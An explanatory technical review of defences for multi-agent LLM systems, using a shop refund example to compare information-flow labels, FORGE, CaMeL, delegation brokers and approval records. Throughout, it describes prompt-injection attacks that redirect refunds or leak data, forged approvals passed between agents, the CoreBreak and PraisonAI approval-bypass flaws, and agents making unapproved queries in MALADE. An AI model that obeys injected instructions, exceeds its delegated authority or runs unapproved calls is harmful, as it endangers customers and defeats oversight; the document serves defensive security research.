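Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to reduce blocked calls. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step. It can also ask a person to endorse a text, which changes the text's label from untrusted to trusted. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

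With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini and unlimited human help, it needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the completed tasks), but its completion rate was slightly lower (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the person approves each request. A careless endorsement does more damage than a careless approval, because every instruction in the endorsed text becomes trusted, including any that the person overlooked.

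### Tracing influence through several agents

FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph. An edge connects two events if the first may have influenced the second. The policies are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In a simplified version of FORGE's notation, the shop could protect Ben with three rules:

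```text
Carries(e, c) :- RecordRead(e, c).
Carries(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), Carries(d, c).
Deny(a)       :- EmailTo(a, r), Carries(a, c), c != r.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event carries customer `c`'s data if it is a read of that customer's record, or if it depends on another event that carries the data. FORGE denies an email to customer `r` if it carries the data of anyone else. The middle rule is recursive, so the engine keeps applying it until it finds no new facts. This matters when the data passes through several agents:

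| Event | Depends on | What FORGE derives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A records agent reads Ben's record | Nothing earlier | Event 1 carries Ben's data |
| 2. The records agent sends a summary to the support agent | Event 1 | Event 2 carries Ben's data |
| 3. The support agent proposes an email to Ana | Event 2 | Event 3 carries Ben's data, so FORGE denies it |

FORGE waits to evaluate the email until the graph contains every event the email depends on. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If a different agent reads Ben's record at the same moment but sends nothing to the support agent, the graph has no path from that read to the email, and the email goes out. A rule based on a shared log of calls might block it.

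FORGE is less precise within a single agent because it assumes that a model's output depends on every message in its history. Once the support agent itself has read Ben's record, FORGE treats all the agent's later emails to Ana as carrying his data. The shop would do better to give each ticket a fresh session.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph contains every relevant event and dependency. FORGE has wrappers for the frameworks LangChain, Google's ADK and Langroid, and for two common Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens its own network connection some other way bypasses these wrappers.

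On AgentDojo, FORGE enforced two different policies on the benchmark's standard GPT-4o agent. In the runs below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's provenance rules | 62.5% | 0.2% |

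The provenance rules check whether the user requested the action and whether its target, such as a bank account, came from an acceptable source. They can therefore allow a call even when the agent has read untrusted text. The attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The middle row measures only part of FIDES, because the standard agent does not hide untrusted text in variables.

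On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, FORGE raised the average success of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The agents received an explanation with each denial and could often correct the call. Gemini's success on airline tasks, however, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on MALADE, in which several GPT-4.1 agents look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US drug-label database. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions.

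### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) goes further than FIDES in separating the planner from the data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, a planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. From these it writes a Python program that contains every step the agent may take. For the missing rug, the program might be:

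```python
ticket = read_ticket("T-88")
ana    = read_record("ana_101")
ben    = read_record("ben_102")
reply  = quarantined_model("Answer the ticket", ticket, ana, ben)
send_email(to=ana.email, body=reply)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the ticket and the records but has no tools, and the planning model never receives the ticket, the records or the reply. If the ticket contains an instruction to change the payout account, the account stays the same because the finished program has no call that changes it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

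A fixed plan does not protect Ben, because the quarantined model can still put Ben's address in the reply even when the program does what the employee wanted. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. This part works much like the labels in FIDES and has similar drawbacks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured these costs by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policy checks off and on. Not all the attacked runs finished, so the attack figures cover only those that did:

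| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but with them the agents completed only about half as many tasks. These figures do not cover leaks that a model causes by mistake, such as the leak of Ben's address, which only the policy checks could stop.

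The plan itself also makes tasks harder to complete, because the planning model has to write code for tool results it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well. They then ran it without policy checks on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

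Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not extend from one agent to the next. In their test, one agent inserted text from a database into its instructions for a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request, and its plan included a step that an attacker had written into the database. Both agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but neither checked whether the message between them contained untrusted data.

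Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits the message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that output can be passed only in the variables, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the second planning model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, again without policy checks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the fix reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for that model might do better.

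Label tracking can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose track of private data when a program skipped a branch, and when code outside the interpreter retried a failed plan. To fix this, they propose a small programming language that labels every value, with a computer-checked proof that private or untrusted inputs cannot influence other results unnoticed. The proof cannot establish that people chose the right labels.

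Randori, an agent written in this language, tests its plan on made-up data before running it on real data, so error messages from real data cannot influence the plan. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate, partly because its planning model is allowed to endorse specific data in advance. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

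### When the next step depends on the ticket

An agent that fixes its plan first has difficulty when the right action depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues count about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as having this dependence, but only 5% of its email, calendar and file tasks. Results can therefore depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without human help, but the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which depended on what other people had written.

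Customer support is closer to the banking tasks, because the agent cannot know before it reads a ticket whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or just an answer. A CaMeL plan can include a branch for each, so that the ticket's text selects a branch but cannot add a new one. This is safe if the shop would let any customer trigger any of the branches, subject to the usual checks on each call.

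A plan gives less protection as its branches multiply. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With the policy checks off, whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions, much as if there had been no plan. Plans for operating a computer also need many branches, because the screen can change in many ways. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. A model's answer determined the path at 24 of the 40 branches.

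Some tasks require the agent to act on text it cannot verify. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both involved a request to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but it could not make the genuine payment either. Ana's claim that her lamp arrived broken poses the same problem for the shop. A label can record that the claim came from a customer, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

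## Authority passed between agents

The shop might try to protect refunds by letting only a support agent read tickets and only a refunds agent use the refund tool. For Ana's lamp, the support agent sends the refunds agent a message asking it to refund 40 dollars for order 4471 to `acct_2047`.

If a ticket contains an injected instruction, the support agent might send the same message with `acct_8812` in it, and the refunds agent would probably act on it. The outsider could then trigger a refund without ever contacting the refunds agent, even though the support agent has no refund tool. Dividing the work keeps the tool away from the agent that reads strangers' text, but that agent can still influence how the tool is used. Separating a planner from an executor has the same weakness if no code checks what the planner passes to the executor.

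### Four experiments on handoffs

Lazer and colleagues tested such handoffs in four of their twelve experiments, using the same four frameworks and model as in the others.

| Experiment | Handoff without an authorization check | Outcome | Outcome with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5: encoded instruction | A decoder with no file access passes decoded text to an executor that can create files | The executor used the file tool in all four frameworks | Not tested |
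| E8: delegated command | A planner that can only read requests passes a command to an executor with a shell | The forbidden command reached the executor in all four, and a detector then blocked it | Not tested |
| E11: injected delegation | One agent turns an instruction in a project summary into a request to an agent that can read files | The second agent read and disclosed a secret file in all four | No access to the file |
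| E12: false identity | An outsider's message includes a made-up approval from a trusted reviewer | The executor created the forbidden file in all four | No file created |

In E5, the LangChain attack only partly succeeded, because a decoding error changed the new file's name. In E8, the detector recognised a well-known type of dangerous command at a simulated shell. The shop could not rely on a similar detector, because a refund to the wrong account looks like any other refund.

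For the protected version of E11, Lazer and colleagues added a stage that checked whether the originating agent was allowed to delegate the action. If not, the stage removed the action and the file path from the request. The second agent also lost its file tool or was replaced by an agent without one. Since the test combined these measures, it doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

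In the protected version of E12, a separate reviewer issued a structured record with the approved action, the file name and a request number. A coordinator checked these fields before the executor could act, so a sentence claiming approval had no effect. The shop could similarly require a supervisor's approval to come from the system where the supervisor logs in. But if the reviewer is a model that reads the outsider's message, the outsider might persuade it to issue a genuine record. Lazer and colleagues report one verdict for each configuration and no success rates, so the results show that such checks can work but not how reliably.

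### A public agent that could start a private one

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a disclosure from Pillar Security, describes a similar gap in the public code repository for Google's ADK. One agent sorted code changes that anyone could propose, and it could add labels and comments. More powerful agents were supposed to run only when a trusted contributor requested it in a comment. But the sorting agent posted from an account that counted as a trusted contributor, so an outsider's text could lead it to post a comment that started a more powerful agent.

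The gate checked which account had posted the comment, but not whether the request came from someone entitled to make it. Lisichkin demonstrated the weakness in a separate test project and reported it to Google on June 2, 2026. Three days later, Lisichkin reported the same weakness in newly added automation whose privileged agent wrote code fixes and had cloud credentials.

Google hardened the repository, removed the affected workflows, and confirmed the second fix on July 21. It considered the impact limited because a maintainer still had to accept any malicious change and code passed through an internal review. Pillar claims this is the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in production. The fault was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK software that developers install.

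Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, instead of a user account, and placing a control between agents that an attacker cannot forge with injected text. On July 2, after the workflows were gone, the sorting agent's account still had a token with broad permissions.

### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, set a strict standard for delegation. They assume that an attacker controls everything a model outputs, and they require that the agent still cannot exceed the authority it was given. They consider four threats, which in the shop could take these forms:

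| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Injected text leads the refunds agent to pay an outsider |
| Token theft or replay | Someone copies an agent's credential from a log and uses it on another machine |
| Privilege escalation | Injected text leads the support agent to request access to the payout account |
| Compromised sub-agent | An attacker takes over the refunds agent, whose credential covers every order |

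From these threats they derive eight requirements. The last column gives their rating of MCP's authorization specification.

| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1: provenance | Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partial |
| R2: attenuation | A handover can narrow authority but never widen it | None |
| R3: sender constraint | Only the agent that received a credential can use it | Partial |
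| R4: short lifetime | Credentials expire soon after issue | Full |
| R5: rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
| R6: revocation | Someone can cancel authority, and the PEPs learn of it promptly | Partial |
| R7: audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | None |
| R8: enforcement outside the model | A PEP authorizes each action, never the model | Partial |

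Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the most important because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

The researchers first built their own runtime to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad credential, passes it to every sub-agent, and leaves each decision to the model. All four attacks succeeded, as one would expect from a runtime designed with none of the eight protections.

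The evidence on real frameworks varies in strength. In a test of LangGraph 1.2.10 with a script in place of the model, the tool node executed calls outside the task. For CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, the evidence comes from reading the classes that execute tools, not from running the attacks. For MCP, it comes from reading the July 2026 specification.

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four threats. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen are less certain, because inspecting the base classes could miss a control elsewhere in the code. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three is presented as an authorization system.

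### What MCP authorization covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does better partly because its authorization model builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. A token stolen from the shop's ticket server therefore should not work at its refund server, although a thief could still use it at the ticket server.

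These rules apply only where developers choose to implement them, because authorization is optional in MCP. The full rating for short lifetimes also looks generous, since issuing short-lived tokens is only a "SHOULD" for authorization servers in the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi's MCP ratings are only a rough guide, because they differ in another table of the same paper, which gives MCP no credit for rotation or revocation and partial credit for audit.

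The specification has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. Within a single client, permissions tend to grow. If a server rejects a call because the token lacks a scope, meaning a named permission, the client requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{required}}$$

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can last a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. If a client keeps its old scopes as it gains new ones, it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. But a support agent that needed to issue one refund in the morning may still have that permission in the afternoon, and if a developer gives the same token to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets all the accumulated scopes.

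Many deployed servers do not meet even these rules. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one authentication flaw.

### Narrowing a token at each handover

Existing standards each cover part of the problem. OAuth Token Exchange can record who is acting for whom. Macaroons, a type of token to which a holder can add restrictions but from which no one can remove them, support attenuation. Other standards tie a token to one program, so a copy does not work elsewhere. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile that combines these properties for handovers between agents, so they built an authorization broker that does. It works as follows:

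1. Each agent proves its identity with a credential that belongs to that particular running program.
2. A person logs in, and the broker creates a token for the authority that the person grants.
3. When an agent delegates, it presents its own token to the broker, which issues a new, short-lived token for the receiving agent. The new token covers only the subtask and cannot exceed the old one.
4. The broker checks every tool call. It verifies the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the agent presenting it is the one it belongs to, and whether the call is within its limits. It then records the chain of delegation in a log.
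5. If someone revokes a token, every token derived from it stops working too.

The broker signs each token with a secret that the agents do not have, so an agent cannot remove a restriction or change the holder's name without invalidating the signature.

Suppose an employee gives the support agent authority to handle Ana's lamp ticket, and the support agent then delegates the refund. If $A_0$ is the employee's authority, $A_1$ the support agent's and $A_2$ the refunds agent's, the broker requires:

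$$A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

| Holder | Permitted actions | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Employee ($A_0$) | Read tickets and orders, email customers, and refund any order up to 100 dollars | End of shift |
| Support agent ($A_1$) | Read Ana's ticket and order 4471, email Ana, and refund order 4471 up to 40 dollars to `acct_2047` | After 30 minutes |
| Refunds agent ($A_2$) | Refund order 4471 up to 40 dollars to `acct_2047` | After 5 minutes |

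The prototype broker describes an action only as a tool and a resource, so the shop would have to add the limits on amount and account. With those limits in place, the refunds agent's token would give these results:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 dollars for order 4471 to `acct_2047` | Allowed | The token covers it |
| Send the same refund to `acct_8812` | Denied | The account is outside the token's limits |
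| Refund Ben's order, 5120 | Denied | The token covers only order 4471 |
| Delegate access to the payout account | Denied | The refunds agent does not have that access |
| Use a copy of the token from another program | Denied | The token belongs to the refunds agent |
| Issue the refund after the employee revokes $A_1$ | Denied | $A_2$ derives from $A_1$ |

The support agent must have refund authority itself to pass it on. An attacker who hijacks the agent could therefore use that authority directly, though only to send up to 40 dollars at a time to Ana's own account. The shop's code could avoid this by delegating straight from the employee to the refunds agent.

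The subset rule limits the authority an agent can pass on but doesn't require it to pass on less than it holds, because every set is a subset of itself. If the support agent's model chooses the new token's limits, it could pass on all of the agent's authority. Ordinary code should set those limits instead, as with tool lists.

### What the broker's tests establish

The broker blocked all four threats in Dantuluri and Sundi's tests. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as loosening a restriction or using a child of a revoked token, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In a further test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so protection against theft depends on keeping each agent's identity credential secure.

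Dantuluri and Sundi tested 2,000 randomly generated delegations. A compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 with a shared credential. The environment is synthetic, and its size determines the larger number. A correct broker permits exactly what a token covers, so the test mainly confirms that the code follows the design. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the fact that, with the broker, the reachable actions depend on the task and do not increase as the system grows.

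The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to make each decision on a laptop and about 5.4 microseconds to issue a new token. Running it on another machine would add network delay. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks they studied or tested it with a live model.

Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a security product based on the same principles. The results come from a separate, unreleased prototype of about 160 lines, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same code.

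### Cancelling authority and limiting its purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) and *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also narrow authority at each handover, but they differ on how that authority ends and how it stays tied to a task.

DelegateGuard stores each agent's grant in a table outside the model. The grant specifies the holder, the purpose, the types of data and operations allowed, the permitted destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A new grant cannot allow anything its parent grant does not, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

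When one agent delegates to another, Bounded Agents gives the receiver only the permissions that are in both the delegator's scope and the fixed scope for the receiver's role. This prevents a support agent from passing an email permission to a refunds agent whose role does not include email. The receiver also inherits the record of what the delegation chain has already used, such as how many of its allowed irreversible actions it has taken, so delegating does not reset these limits.

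| | DelegateGuard | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancellation | Revoking a grant cancels every grant below it | No operation for this |
| Expiry | Not in the prototype | Authority expires at a set time |
| Purpose | A label that narrows at each handover | A list of permitted and forbidden actions and resources, fixed before the session |
| Forbidden combinations of actions | No | Yes |

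Early cancellation matters when work waits in a queue. If the employee cancels Ana's refund at ten but the refunds agent starts the job at eleven, the permission should no longer work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five such cases. DelegateGuard blocked all five, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let them through because the destinations were still on the list. But without an expiry time, a grant that everyone forgets to revoke remains valid. The shop would want both early cancellation and expiry times, which Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has.

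DelegateGuard writes a purpose as a path, so `lamp-ticket/refund` falls within `lamp-ticket`. The agent supplies the purpose with each action it proposes, so a hijacked agent could label a harmful action with a permitted purpose. In the tests, such labels gave an attacker no extra authority because the limits on data and destinations still applied. Those limits probably provide most of the protection, and the label is more useful for auditing.

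Bounded Agents has a more substantial purpose check. Whoever starts the session declares which actions and resources the task needs, and the model cannot change this declaration. For the lamp ticket, the employee's software could permit a refund on order 4471 and explicitly forbid any change to the payout account.

Muruaga tested the design on 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, inserting the attacker's call directly so that the results didn't depend on whether the model resisted. The purpose check accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks that deleted or altered data. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated data, such as adding a false calendar entry. Across the whole test, 18 attacks still succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker's action was of the same type as one the user's task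 required.

These checks also keep agents from completing some legitimate work. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

### Misuse within a narrow grant

Some attacks need only an action that the agent is allowed to take. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which required a forbidden combination of actions, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded. Muruaga leaves checking individual argument values to other controls, such as the per-call rules described earlier.

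DelegateGuard has a similar limit. In 45 attacked workflows with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced leaks from 38 to nine. All nine occurred in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of data sent. A harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same holder, purpose and destination, so such a monitor has to treat them alike.

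A mistake in the first grant can do more damage because every later grant may inherit it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked correctly.

The same limit applies to Dantuluri and Sundi's result for the confused deputy. Their broker can block that threat only when the attacker wants something the token does not allow. In the shop, the support agent's permission to email Ana also lets it send her Ben's address, unless a separate rule tracks the data.

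## Matching the executed call to the proposed and approved one

Ana's missing rug cost 240 dollars, and the shop lets an agent refund at most 100 dollars on its own. A supervisor has to approve anything larger. Three things must then be true of one and the same call: the model proposed it, the supervisor approved it, and the dispatcher ran it. In symbols:

$$c_{\text{proposed}} = c_{\text{approved}} = c_{\text{executed}}$$

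Two calls are equal here only if they use the same tool and argument values on behalf of the same user. Smaller refunds are approved by the policy rather than by the supervisor.

Each step can look correct even when the executed call doesn't match the proposed and approved one. For example, the supervisor may approve a refund of 240 dollars and the dispatcher may issue one of 420. A call may also satisfy every refund rule even though no model proposed it. In that case, safeguards attached to the model, such as input filters and system prompt instructions, have no effect.

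### How a run pauses and resumes

Approval works best as one possible outcome of the policy. Besides allowing or denying the rug refund, the PDP can return "ask", and the PEP then holds the call. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes the process in ADK, where the feature is still experimental:

1. The model proposes a call to a tool that requires confirmation. A developer can require it for every call or write a function that decides from the arguments. In Google's example, only reimbursements above 1,000 dollars need it.
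2. ADK issues a confirmation request with an ID and a short explanation, and the tool waits.
3. A person answers in ADK's web interface, or another program passes on an answer from email or chat. The answer repeats the request's ID and contains a yes or a no.
4. ADK resumes the run, and the tool either proceeds or returns a rejection.

The supervisor may take hours to answer, and the program may restart in the meantime. The framework then has to rebuild the pending refund call from stored data. If it doesn't compare the rebuilt call with the original, it may run a different refund from the one the supervisor approved. Khan's tests showed that pausing one call may also leave parallel actions running.

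The supervisor's approval should not exempt the refund from the shop's other rules. The PDP can evaluate the refund again with the approval added to the runtime state. The approval satisfies the rule about large refunds, but the account must still belong to the customer. The PDP would therefore deny a refund to `acct_8812` even if the supervisor had overlooked the account number.

An approver may also change the call, and the executed call then has to match the edited version. In another of Google's examples, an employee requests days off and the manager can grant fewer. The tool uses the smaller of the two numbers, so a typing error by the manager cannot grant more days than the employee requested.

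### The CoreBreak flaws

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented four flaws under the name CoreBreak. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, each flaw allowed a tool to run without a matching call from the model. The flaws affect Amazon's AgentCore harness (a managed service that runs an agent's loop), Google's ADK for Python, and two Vercel packages that connect applications to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode.

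The details below come from AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) and from public vulnerability records. The record for Google is OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), and those for Vercel are NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026).

| Product | Precondition | Missing check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | An authenticated caller, and a harness with at least one tool | Whether a tool call in the request came from the model | The service rejects tool calls that the caller supplies in the final message |
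| Google ADK (CVE-2026-18236) | An attacker who can add or alter events in the session history | Whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, and whether the arguments matched the original call | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's Codex package (CVE-2026-64650) | Linux, an active session with tools from the host, and untrusted code already in the sandbox | Whether a request matched a tool call by the model | Version 1.0.29 requires a short-lived, one-time authorization for that exact tool and input |
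| Vercel's OpenCode package (CVE-2026-64651) | The same | The same | The same change, in version 1.0.28 |

The risk depends partly on what access an attacker needs. To exploit Vercel's flaws, an attacker must already have code running in the sandbox, whereas Google scored the ADK flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the assumption that the attacker has no privileges. trackr.live points out that whether an outsider can reach the session history without logging in depends on how the developer built the application.

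Before ADK version 2.5.0, a stored confirmation did not by itself show that the person had approved the tool and arguments that ran. ADK's mode for resuming runs also did not check whether the model or the user had written a tool call. Version 2.5.0 fixed both problems.

Vercel's fix comes closest to ensuring that the executed call matches the proposed one, because the authorization has to match a call that the software observed the model make. Errors in the vulnerability records could confuse a team installing the update. The NVD record for the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package in its text, and Lutra Security's record for OpenCode gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version but lists every version below 1.0.29 as affected. Installing at least 1.0.29 of both packages avoids the ambiguity.

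Two controls from earlier sections would have limited the damage. A short tool list would have helped because, as AWS notes, the AgentCore flaw gave access only to the tools the customer had configured. A refund rule in the tool adapter or at the payment service would still have applied.

Vercel released its fixes on July 10 and Google on July 16, and AWS had corrected its service by July 31. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before presenting them, and trackr.live found no public record of attacks using them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722* mentions reported exploitation of the Codex flaw, but the official record does not.

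### The dispute over Strands

AWS's fix does not cover Strands, the open-source agent kit that the AgentCore harness is built on. When the message history ends with a tool call, the Python version of Strands runs that tool without calling the model again. This is useful for resuming a paused run, provided the call came from the model.

According to Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, an agent treats its message history as trusted input, so the application must build that history itself or load it from storage that only the application can write to. If a Python application has to accept history that callers can influence, Strands Agents advises developers to remove tool calls from the end of it before using it. This does not make the rest of the history safe, because a false tool result there can still mislead the model.

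Critics object that developers who build directly on Strands have no CVE to track and no corrected version to install. According to trackr.live, AWS states that AgentCore Runtime, its service for hosting customers' own agent code, "provides no server-side protection" against this kind of input, although it does authenticate callers and isolate sessions.

The Strands position is defensible for a library. A managed service can reject any tool call in a caller's request, but a library receives a list of messages and cannot easily tell who wrote each one. The shop's developers can tell, because they wrote the code that accepts the employee's request. They can make that code accept only plain text and add it to a history kept on their own server.

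Even so, the default makes a serious mistake easy, as does the frameworks' default of running a refund tool without a rule. A library could give each model reply an identifier and run a stored tool call only if it has a valid identifier. Vercel's packages now do this in a different form. The shop would still have to protect the data store that holds the identifiers.

### An approval reused by tool name

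PraisonAI, another open-source agent framework, stored approvals under the tool's name alone, so approving one call also approved every later call to that tool during the run, whatever its arguments. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), appeared on April 10, and the flaw later received the number CVE-2026-56074.

The approval prompt made this worse. According to the advisory, reproduced in full in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2946* (2026), the prompt showed the specific command and asked about "this" tool, so a user could reasonably believe they were approving only that command. In the shop, a supervisor who approved Ana's 240-dollar rug refund would unknowingly have approved every other refund in the run.

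The advisory recommends storing a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments together, or asking for approval again each time a high-risk tool is called. Its records differ on which version contains the fix. OSV gives 4.5.128, which is higher than any listed release of the package, while VulnCheck's *PraisonAI* gives 1.5.128. A July record describes the same missing check for file writes in every version before 1.6.78 (Lutra Security, *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Tool Approval Cache Bypass*, 2026). It is unclear whether the first fix missed some tools or a later release brought the flaw back, but 1.6.78 is the sensible minimum version.

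Two further PraisonAI advisories in GitLab's database describe other flaws in the approval step. In one, the framework did not check whether a chat reply came from a designated approver or whether it answered the request at hand. In the other, the framework checked for approval only after running the tool, so a call it reported as rejected had already taken effect.

### What an approval should record

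A broad approval isn't always a bug. Some products offer one deliberately, and the trouble starts when people or programs mistake it for a narrow one. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compared the public documentation of five designs and found that a favourable decision covers quite different things:

| Design | What the decision covers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | One tool call |
| OpenAI Codex | One command, or a category of commands for a session |
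| Claude Code | Every call that matches an "allow" rule |
| Amazon AgentCore | One tool call, approved by a policy and not by a person |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (a design document) | One exact action, until an expiry time |

If the shop moved from one product to another and kept only a field marked "approved", it would lose this information. For the rug, a sound record could look like this:

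```json
{
  "requested_for": "employee_42",
  "approved_by": "supervisor_17",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4502", "amount": 240, "account": "acct_2047"},
  "scope": "ticket T-88",
  "expires": "10:30",
  "uses_left": 1
}
```

Both names have to come from login systems, not from message text, which could contain a made-up approval like the one in Lazer and colleagues' false-identity experiment. The record also has to be stored where neither the model nor its tools can change it.

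To compare calls reliably, the PEP can convert the user, tool, arguments and scope to one standard form and compute a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes. If $h$ is the digest of the approved call, the PEP runs a call $c$ only when four conditions hold:

$$H(c) = h \;\wedge\; \text{time} < t_{\text{expiry}} \;\wedge\; n > 0 \;\wedge\; D(c, \Sigma) = \text{ALLOW}$$

Here $H$ computes the digest, $n$ is the number of uses left, and $D$ is the policy decision in the current state $\Sigma$, which now includes the approval. Suppose the amount changes after the supervisor has agreed:

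| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The model proposes a refund of 240 dollars | The PEP holds it, because the amount is above 100 |
| 10:05 | The supervisor approves | The system creates the record above |
| 10:07 | The model adds the 15-dollar delivery charge and calls the tool with 255 dollars | The PEP holds the new call, because its digest differs |
| 10:12 | The supervisor approves 255 dollars | A new record replaces the old one |
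| 10:13 | The dispatcher receives the refund of 255 dollars | The refund runs and uses up the record |
| 10:14 | A retry requests the same refund | The PEP refuses it, because no uses are left |

The PEP stops the call at 10:07 because the supervisor has not approved that amount, even though Ana may well be owed the delivery charge. A check on only the tool and the order number would have let the call through.

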